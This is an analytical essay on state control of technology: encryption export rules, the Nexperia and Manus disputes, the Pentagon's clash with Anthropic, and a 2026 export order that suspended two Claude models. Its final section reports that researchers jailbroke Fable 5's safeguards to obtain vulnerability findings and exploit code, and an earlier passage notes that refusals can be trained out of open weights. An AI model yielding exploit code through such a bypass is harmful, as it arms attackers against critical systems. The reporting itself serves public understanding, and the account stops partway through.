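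Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic copy that contained the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. But it added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harms are "real, not merely conjectural" and that its rules would reduce them. Because the government had just amended the encryption rules, the court sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether they met this test.

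The same amendments left Bernstein without a final ruling. The Ninth Circuit had agreed to rehear his case before a larger panel and withdrawn the 1999 opinion, which therefore set no precedent. *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (Brausch, 2016), a case summary, reports that the court returned the case to the trial judge in April 2000 without holding the rehearing. Bernstein then challenged the new rules. *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) recounts that a government lawyer told the court in 2002 that officials would not enforce several parts of them. The judge ruled in 2003 that Bernstein lacked standing because he could not show that the government was likely to use the rules against him. As in the *Progressive* case, the government retreated before a higher court could decide the main question.

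### Liberalisation, 1996–2000

In late 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department. Companies could now export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery, a looser form of escrow in which a private firm could hold the spare key. Few customers wanted key recovery either. In 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products and allowed stronger ones for banks and some other industries.

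The rules of January 2000 removed most of the remaining limits. After a single technical review, a company could sell products with keys of any length to most private customers abroad. According to LWN, a news site for Linux users, researchers no longer needed a licence for every reader of their code, although they still had to send encryption items to the Commerce Department. The government kept its bans on exports to embargoed countries.

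### Why control failed, and what delay achieved

By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. An American company barred from selling strong encryption abroad therefore often lost the sale to a foreign competitor. Switching was probably harder for customers than the count suggests, because most people used whatever encryption came with their American browser or operating system, though a foreign government or a careful criminal needed only one good program.

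The encryption program PGP came out in 1991. To contain it, export officials would have had to stop every copy and find everyone who already had one, whereas Britain could keep an ironclad out of the American Civil War by holding the ship in its dock.

Commercial opposition made the policy politically hard to sustain. A few professors and inventors had opposed the 1978 secrecy orders, but twenty years later the opponents of encryption controls included the software industry, which wanted to sell over the internet and needed customers to trust it with their credit card numbers. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Bernstein's victory that May added to the pressure, but the government might well have given way without it.

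The controls still delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products for most of the 1990s. This was probably valuable to the NSA, because many intelligence targets are careless and use the default settings, but outsiders cannot measure how much the agency learned. In 2015, long after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites and browsers into using weak "export-grade" keys, which programmers had never removed from the software.

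### Encryption and AI models

Publishing a model's weights puts the government in much the same position as the release of PGP did. Anyone can copy the files, and no order to the developer can recall the copies. Chinese companies also publish capable models, which limits what controls on domestic developers can achieve. Businesses that build products on free weights have a commercial reason to oppose controls. A developer can publish a weakened version, trained to refuse dangerous requests, but a skilled user with the weights can often train the refusals away.

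One programmer could write PGP, but building a frontier AI model takes a large company and a great many chips. There are therefore few possible foreign suppliers, and a government has a better chance of reaching a developer before publication. Running the largest models also requires expensive hardware, which PGP did not.

The free speech argument is probably weaker for model weights than for source code. The judges in *Bernstein* protected source code because programmers read it and use it to explain ideas, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Developers could reply that researchers exchange weights to study them, and that the Sixth Circuit protected code despite its practical function. No court has settled whether the reasoning in these cases extends to weights.

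When an AI model runs only on its developer's servers, customers receive its answers but not a copy of the model, so it cannot spread as PGP did unless someone steals the weights. Zimmermann could not have withdrawn PGP even under a court order, but Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* reports that Anthropic switched off two models for all its customers in June 2026 to comply with a US export directive. A company can also give different customers different versions, as Netscape did, and change them later.

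Customers who lose access to one of these models can still turn to a foreign company, and businesses that depend on the model will complain, as software firms did in the 1990s. An order to switch off a model can therefore keep its capabilities from the public only until a developer beyond the government's reach offers something equally good.

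## Dutch and Chinese orders over chip and AI firms

Nexperia, a chip maker in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, had a Chinese owner and factories in Europe and Asia, so more than one government could act against it. By contrast, an American company that wanted to sell strong encryption abroad in the 1990s needed permission from only one government. The Dutch government restrained Nexperia in September 2025, and four days later the Chinese government retaliated against another part of the company. Carmakers ran short of chips, and the United States and China negotiated over the firm. In 2026 China also made the American company Meta give up Manus, an AI developer that had moved from China to Singapore.

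### The order of 30 September 2025

Nexperia, which began as part of the Dutch electronics company Philips, makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. Chinese investors bought it in 2017, and the Chinese company Wingtech acquired a majority stake in 2019. This ownership worried several governments. According to *Beantwoording verzoek over tijdslijn* (2025), a timeline that Vincent Karremans sent to the Dutch parliament as minister of economic affairs, Britain forced Nexperia to sell a chip plant in Wales and Germany excluded it from subsidies. In late 2023 Nexperia approached the Dutch ministry to discuss these concerns.

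On 18 September 2025 the ministry heard that money, technology and intellectual property were moving out of Nexperia to a foreign company. Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, controlled the foreign company and owned most of it. There were also advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European factories and research sites once enough had moved. On 25 September Karremans decided in principle to intervene, and he issued his order on 30 September.

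Karremans used the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which is meant to keep essential goods available in an emergency. No minister had invoked it since 1952 (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act*, 2025). The order let him block or reverse company decisions that could harm Nexperia, its future as a European business or Europe's chip supply (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). *European vehicle production at risk after Nexperia governance dispute* (Mishra, 2025) lists relocating parts of the business and dismissing executives among the steps that needed consent. The order could last at most one year, and ordinary production could continue.

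Karremans said he was only supervising the company and had not taken it over. He did not run its factories, but his veto over relocation, dismissals and strategy gave him a great deal of control.

The ministry at first did not disclose the order because it concerned confidential business matters. Third parties made it public on 12 October, and Karremans informed parliament two days later in a letter, *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). He wrote that he had neither taken instructions from any other country nor consulted one.

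The United States may not have asked for the order, but its policy helped create the emergency. It was about to extend trade restrictions to companies at least half owned by certain listed firms. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that this rule would cover Nexperia because of its Chinese shareholder, the holding company Yuching. The Dutch government was seeking an exemption, and a Dutch court later found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy because of the coming sanctions.

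### The separate court case

Minister Karremans's order did not remove Zhang or affect Wingtech's shares, but press accounts often conflate it with a court case that began the next day. Dutch News' *Minister to brief parliament on "historic" takeover at Nexperia* (2025), for example, reported that the government's decision was made in a closed court hearing.

On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that deals with company disputes, to investigate how Zhang was running the firm. The judges provisionally suspended him on 2 October. After a hearing on 6 and 7 October they extended the suspension for the length of the case and appointed a temporary director with a decisive vote. They also placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator. Yuching still owned these shares but lost its majority of votes. The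 one share left out of this arrangement allowed Yuching to attend meetings and see shareholder information.

The judges justified their decision on company-law grounds. They provisionally found reason to suspect that Zhang had enriched himself through a conflict of interest, endangered the group's finances and improperly tried to dismiss staff and fellow directors.

The order and the court case were legally separate, but they affected each other. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the state had joined the case as an interested party to explain its order. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wrote in *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, a statement on a later ruling, that the order "plays no role" in its decision. But it doubted Nexperia's management partly because the company had stopped honouring agreements with the minister's department.

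A foreign government has less reason to care about the distinction between a court and a ministry, because international law treats both as organs of the state. The Chinese government could see both measures as one Dutch campaign against a Chinese investor.

### China's export ban and the Dutch retreat

China had an obvious way to respond because Nexperia's European and Asian factories depend on each other. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs explained in a second letter to parliament, on 19 November, that European factories, mainly in Germany and Britain, produce most of the company's silicon wafers. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them.

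On 4 October Chinese officials told the Dutch that an export control aimed specifically at Nexperia would take effect that day, requiring the company's Chinese plants to have a licence to deliver chips to customers. Nobody knew how the licensing would work, approvals were slow, and some customers had to stop production. The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia* reports that Honda halted production of some cars and Mercedes-Benz looked for other sources.

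China claimed that the Netherlands had invoked the Act unlawfully. The Dutch government's published reply described its talks with Beijing and the independence of its courts, but offered no legal argument. Karremans complained in turn that export controls exist to stop dangerous technology from spreading and that governments should not use them without clear security grounds. He had a point, since hardly anyone fears the spread of simple car chips. But he had applied an emergency supply law to a corporate governance dispute, so China could make a similar complaint about him.

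On 1 November the White House announced that the United States and China had discussed restoring Nexperia's deliveries. China then began to approve exports, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order, fifty days after issuing it. He wrote that suspending it would help the talks with China, that Nexperia no longer showed signs of the behaviour that had alarmed him, and that the court's measures gave him further confidence. Nexperia still had to inform him if it moved equipment or knowledge between its sites.

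Karremans could suspend only his own order. The court had suspended Zhang and transferred the shares, so the minister could not offer to reverse those measures as a concession to Beijing, and Wingtech still did not control its subsidiary after the diplomatic settlement.

A Volt member of parliament accepted that Karremans had needed to intervene but criticised his handling of it as messy. According to the Tweede Kamer's debate record, the member asked whether Karremans had properly judged how China would react, and why parliament had to wait until 14 October for information. In written answers, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs maintained that the Act was the only suitable and proportionate measure among those it had examined.

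It is hard to judge whether the order worked. Karremans believed that Nexperia's European production would soon have disappeared without it. He may be right, but his view rests largely on reports about plans that Zhang never got to carry out. Supplies to European industry, which the order was meant to protect, became less secure for several weeks. China's export ban came after both the order and Zhang's suspension, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order alone would have provoked it.

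### Rival lawsuits in two countries

On 11 February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia and kept its measures in place. It made no finding on mismanagement, which it can decide only after the investigators report. The judges noted that Nexperia's Chinese divisions had split from the European and Southeast Asian ones since the court's first measures in October 2025. The Chinese divisions complained that headquarters had stopped sending them wafers, and headquarters replied that the Chinese divisions were ignoring its instructions.

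At a hearing in January, lawyers for Zhang and Wingtech presented Zhang as a businessman steering Nexperia through geopolitical trouble and said the Dutch government had taken Wingtech by surprise. After the ruling, Wingtech said it was "profoundly disappointed and strongly dissatisfied" (Li, 2026, *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*). Nexperia welcomed the decision in its *Update on company developments* (2026).

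In May, Wingtech sued Nexperia and its managers in a court in Dongguan, in southern China, asking for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of control. By 1 September the court had frozen assets worth about 2.14 billion yuan, as well as Nexperia's stakes in several Chinese subsidiaries (Global Times, *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*, 2026). Nexperia said this would not affect its daily operations (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*).

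In September a Dutch court in Arnhem let Wingtech question Nexperia's directors under oath, but only about the repayment of a loan (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia-eigenaar mag bestuurders onder ede verhoren*, 2026).

In November Nexperia confirmed that it was claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and Nexperia's own Chinese arm (Nieuws.nl, *Nexperia eist 2 miljard dollar van Wingtech in rechtszaken*, 2026). Nexperia alleged that they had broken internal agreements and built a competing supply chain in China. Wingtech rejected the allegations and accused the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026).

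On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber went further, forbidding Wingtech to obstruct Nexperia's business and ordering it to withdraw claims from the Chinese lawsuit, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeyed. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) reports that the judges also told Wingtech not to enforce an asset freeze that a Chinese court had granted that month. In a statement carried in Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026), Wingtech said that it would appeal and that the ruling had no legal effect in China. The ruling's practical effect may therefore depend on what Wingtech owns outside China.

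By 16 November the court-appointed officials were preparing to ask investors whether they would buy a stake in Nexperia, possibly a majority. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials denied planning to divide the company, but that Wingtech said they had proposed separating the Chinese operations. The dispute has badly hurt Wingtech's finances. Yicai Global reports that its revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026, and that it lost 623 million yuan, compared with a profit of 1.5 billion yuan a year earlier.

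### China's powers over its AI developers

The Chinese government has several ways to keep an AI company's technology in the country. One is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. In August 2020 the government added algorithms that recommend content based on users' data. The United States was then pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell its video app TikTok, and the change required ByteDance to get Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale. The export rules cover technology that leaves China through investment or technical cooperation as well as through sales.

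Under rules in force since January 2021, China also reviews foreign investment that could affect national security. An office at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, conducts the reviews and can forbid a deal or make the parties reverse a completed one. By 2026 Beijing reportedly also required approval for American investment in ByteDance and the AI developers Moonshot AI and StepFun, according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

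Chinese authorities can restrict people as well as companies. Exit law lets them stop a citizen from leaving China if they decide the departure could endanger national security or interests. An exit ban on engineers helps keep their know-how in the country.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China and raised $75 million in May 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark. It then closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, which helped it avoid American limits on investment in Chinese AI, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In December Meta announced it was buying Manus for more than $2 billion.

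Several Chinese agencies began to review the deal in January 2026. In March the authorities restricted two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China, as The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports. On 27 April the NDRC prohibited foreign investment in Manus and required the parties to cancel the completed acquisition.

Beijing objected that the purchase would transfer advanced technology to a foreign buyer. It had earlier called the deal a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out China's technology base. Meta said the deal "complied fully with applicable law".

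The legal basis for the order is less clear than the motive. Small (2026), in *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus*, reports that China had been investigating whether the deal broke its export control and technology transfer laws. But a ban on foreign investment and an order to cancel a completed purchase look more like the result of an investment security review. This is an inference, because the press reports of the order do not identify a statute.

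It is also uncertain how a Chinese agency gained authority over a company in Singapore. IBTimes UK writes that Chinese law treats intellectual property as a domestic asset if domestic teams developed it in China, wherever the holding company is registered. That probably overstates the law. The same article, relying on *The New York Times*, places Manus's developers in Beijing and Wuhan at the time of the deal, which is hard to reconcile with reports that the company had closed its Chinese offices. A narrower argument would be that Manus exported controlled technology when it moved to Singapore, before Meta was involved. In practice, China had a simpler advantage because two of the founders could not leave the country.

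In April a person briefed on the decision told the *Financial Times* that a completed deal was hard to unwind, and that the order was mostly a warning and a bargaining chip before a summit between Xi and Trump. The companies nevertheless unwound it, and by June Meta had cut all operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026). On 11 August Manus announced that it would become independent again because it had to "comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026). It would delete data that affected users had created since 29 December 2025, so they had to make their own backups. *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026), in the Chinese state-run China Daily, called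 it a rare unwinding of a prominent cross-border technology deal.

### Law, speed, publicity and courts

In its first public statement, the Dutch government named the law it was using, so lawyers and members of parliament could debate whether an emergency supply law suited the problem. China gave Meta and Manus a clear instruction but gave the public little reasoning. A named law and a list of the technologies concerned would have helped foreign investors judge which other deals China might cancel.

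Karremans issued his order twelve days after the first reports, while the NDRC took almost four months over Manus. But China took only four days to answer the Dutch order with an export control. Both governments moved fastest when something was about to leave a factory they controlled, or could be stopped there. By the time China ordered Meta to give up Manus, Meta had built the technology into some of its own products, and nobody outside the company can easily check what its engineers learned.

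Neither government was open at first. The Dutch told China about the order on the day they issued it, but did not tell their own parliament for two weeks. Karremans later published letters, a timeline and answers to questions, while the NDRC issued only a brief statement on Manus.

Companies also had better access to judges in the Netherlands. The parties could object to the minister's order, and Wingtech argued against Zhang's suspension at a public hearing. But the February ruling did not concern the order, so it offers no guidance on whether a minister may use the Goods Availability Act this way. In China, the foreign investment law makes security review decisions final. If the NDRC relied on that law, Meta could not appeal, and a company whose two founders could not leave the country had strong reason not to try. The consultant Duncan Clark, quoted by IBTimes UK, expects founders to conclude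 that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Some may instead start their companies elsewhere, which would leave Beijing with fewer developers to restrain.

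## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sued the US government twice on 9 March 2026, whereas Meta had little chance to fight China's order over Manus in court. Ten days earlier, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that they were ending the government's dealings with Anthropic. They wanted to use Claude in ways that the company's terms forbade, but they did not object to Anthropic building it.

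### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its ordinary one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human making the decision.

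That autumn the department asked for a contract covering "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, according to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an under secretary at the Pentagon, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft terms for three months.

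Anthropic thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

The Pentagon replied that the government, not a supplier, decides how to fight within the law. Hegseth told Amodei that other companies had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. Michael later described two episodes that had worried him. By his account, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

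The Pentagon had a point, since a commander can hardly stop during an operation to call a software company. Its case was strongest on surveillance, where Anthropic was asking the military to give up some things that Congress had not banned. Its case was weaker on autonomous weapons, because Anthropic was judging the limits of its own product, which it knew better than the Pentagon did. The department could also have switched to another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it do so.

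On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He threatened otherwise to designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on social media for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. He did not carry out his threat to use the Defense Production Act.

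### The Defense Production Act

Truman's government found the Act's original seizure powers too cumbersome to use on the steel mills, and those powers lapsed in 1953. But three of the Act's titles remain important.

Title I contains the powers to compel companies. Under a priority order, a company must fill the government's order before anyone else's. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that agencies regularly use priority orders, including for software. Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract, and lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks national defence needs. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way in the Korean War. Officials have hardly used the allocation power since, except to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

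Title III provides money, through loans and purchase commitments, to increase the supply of goods that the government considers essential.

Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government gather information from industry. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required AI developers to report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The government has since rescinded the order. Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the law does not cover AI at all, but requiring a company to file a report is much less intrusive than requiring it to supply a product.

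When Hegseth made his threat, the Act was due to expire at the end of September 2026. On 22 October Trump used it to support oil production and refining, so the administration was treating it as still in force, which suggests that Congress had extended it. Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) identifies the power as section 303, which is in Title III. It is less certain that Title I continues unchanged, because the reports of Trump's order do not mention a renewal.

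### Three possible demands on Anthropic

Hegseth never said exactly what he would order Anthropic to do, and the legal answer depends on it.

The Pentagon already had Claude on the usual terms and was trying to change them. Anthropic would have had little ground to refuse if the government had only demanded Claude ahead of other customers on those terms.

Whether the government could demand the same model without the two contractual restrictions is a closer question. The government could say that the product would have the same weights and abilities, and that the allocation power expressly lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, so the government would be ordering something the company offers to nobody. The regulations partly support Anthropic, because they normally let a company reject an order for an item it does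 not supply, or from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's appeals court, who thinks that if Congress wanted to force companies to supply products they do not ordinarily make, it should have said so clearly. Under the major questions doctrine, courts are also reluctant to find very broad powers in vague statutes. Even so, Rozenshtein thought the broad wording on allocation favoured the government in this second dispute, although he later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in its lawsuit.

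The government would have had the most trouble with an order to retrain Claude so that it no longer refused certain tasks, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology, but a court might not accept that this covers rebuilding a product without the company's consent.

In 2015 and 2016 the FBI asked courts to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, which lets courts issue orders in support of their existing powers. A magistrate judge in New York refused, saying that Congress had chosen not to give the government this authority. The Defense Production Act would be a better basis than the All Writs Act because it explicitly allows some compulsion. But Anthropic could also claim that its training choices are a form of expression,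 and that the First Amendment protects it from having to build a model that expresses values it rejects. The courts have not settled that question.

A company that disobeys an order under the Act risks criminal penalties, so Anthropic would probably have complied under protest and asked a judge for emergency relief. Hegseth may have hoped the threat alone would be enough. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work.

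### Two designations under different laws

On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic under two statutes, each with its own definition of a supply-chain risk.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Enacted** | 2011, in the National Defense Authorization Act, out of concern about attacks through global technology suppliers | 2018, in the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
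| **Risk** | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" information technology |
| **What Hegseth's designation barred** | Anthropic's products in purchases for the department's national security systems, including through subcontractors | Sales to the department, and contractors' use of Claude in their work for it |
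| **What it left open** | Other agencies' purchases, and contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic | Contractors' use of Claude in work for anyone else |
| **Where Anthropic sued** | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |

Hegseth's social media post went much further than either law, because it told contractors to drop Anthropic even for work unrelated to the military. The government later conceded that no statute allowed this. But contractors could not safely ignore the defense secretary, and law firms advised clients to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. Anthropic estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the measures stood.

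Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), its main filing in the Washington case, accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. It objected to the use of a law aimed at hostile saboteurs to punish an American company for its public statements and its position in contract talks.

### From the March injunction to the May hearing

Judge Rita Lin in California acted first, issuing a preliminary injunction on 26 March that blocked Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under § 3252. She did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and left it free to change suppliers by lawful means.

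Two weeks later, on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. Its *Order* (2026) weighed the harm to each side without deciding whether the designation was lawful. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably lose money it could never recover, but gave more weight to the problem of making the military keep an unwanted AI supplier during a war. They also quoted Amodei's statement that the "vast majority" of customers would be unaffected, which weakened the company's argument that it needed urgent relief.

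At the hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao doubted that they could overrule Hegseth's assessment of the risk. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao calling the technology a "fundamental black box". The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, openly criticized Hegseth's decision.

By then parts of the government were seeking more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and gave some government partners access. News outlets reported that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, had begun using it.

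### The California ruling of 27 August

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin sided with Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by punishing it without notice or a chance to respond. She also held that § 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage, not at a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms.

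Michael wrote the government's justification, a four-page memo, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's rules required its under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, wrote it himself.

The government also changed its explanation. Michael first warned that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence, which nobody rebutted, that it could not access or change a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems, and that the department tested each new model before using it. In response, the government argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future update.

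On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The email is perhaps the most damaging evidence against the government, because a new contract would not stop a supplier who intended sabotage. The government argued that continuing to negotiate showed it was not punishing speech. Lin thought the negotiations showed that officials were willing to make a deal once they had publicly punished the company.

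Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that Trump lacked the constitutional or statutory power to order every agency to stop using its products. The company defeated the measures because of how and why officials had imposed them, so the ruling still leaves room for a president to drop a supplier for better reasons.

### The D.C. Circuit's answer

On 25 September the Washington court upheld the § 4713 designation two to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Katsas wrote for the majority that when Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, it manipulates the model in the statute's sense. The government did not have to show a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the test turns "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic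 does it".

Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Washington court's majority said it did not disagree with Lin's conclusions, and the two readings of the statutes are compatible because § 3252 refers to an adversary, while § 4713 refers to any person. The courts' free speech rulings are much harder to reconcile. Lin found unlawful retaliation and the Washington court rejected that claim, even though Hegseth made both designations on the same day over the same dispute.

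Lin stressed that the two disputed restrictions were only contract terms, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the Washington majority focused on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude. A military buyer has good reason to worry about a model that may refuse a task, even if its developer means well. But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the majority's reading could let an agency designate almost any of them. A developer's protection would then depend largely on how strictly judges enforce the law's other conditions, such as the requirement that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

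On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for the department. Contractors can use Claude in work for other customers, and the ruling does not bar other federal agencies from buying it.

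### Powers over supply, not development

None of these measures limited what Anthropic could build. An order under Title I would have required the company to supply more to the government. Anthropic lost a customer and some of that customer's contractors because of the designations, but it could still train its next model without anyone's permission. It announced Mythos five weeks after Hegseth's decision.

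Losing government business could eventually slow a developer by leaving it less money for chips and staff. But the government's lawyers told Lin that Anthropic's valuation had risen, and in April the Washington judges cited evidence that the company's public refusal had attracted customers. A company that depended mainly on military contracts would be much more vulnerable.

Exclusion would also be a poor response to a dangerous model, because the developer could still sell it to private customers at home and abroad. When the government wanted to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models in June, it used export law instead.

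## The export order that took Fable 5 offline

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company immediately needed a licence to let foreigners use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It had no quick way to tell which users were foreigners, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic and fought it in two courts, but this had not taken any of its models off the market.

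### From release to return

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier, on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block most cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. About 200 firms had access to Mythos 5 this way, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

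According to The Irish Times, federal agencies had been trying out Mythos for several weeks before the release, and several officials had worried that attackers could use it against critical infrastructure such as the financial system. The administration still let the release go ahead. An executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June set up voluntary early access to frontier models but gave officials no power to block their release.

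News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, which required a licence for any export of the two models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", until further notice. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and gave no reason. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's staff in California. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, called the order a misunderstanding and promised to comply.

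Technical staff from Anthropic met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. Tom Brown, a co-founder, later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept in the background to reduce friction. On 26 June Lutnick partly relented, though Fable 5 stayed offline. His second letter dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for "trusted partners", more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies listed in an annex. The exemption also covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

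Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June. His announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the risks of the models reaching the wrong users. Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after it went offline. Mythos 5 returned at first only to American organisations. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give it to the other Glasswing members, but said it was still coordinating with the government before doing so.

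### Two accounts of the bypass

Both sides agree on the events that led to the order. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also rents it computing power, found a jailbreak, or a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government heard about the researchers' report and then issued the order.

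David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could use Fable 5 as a working cyberweapon. He said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were the last resort against a company that put its product ahead of safety.

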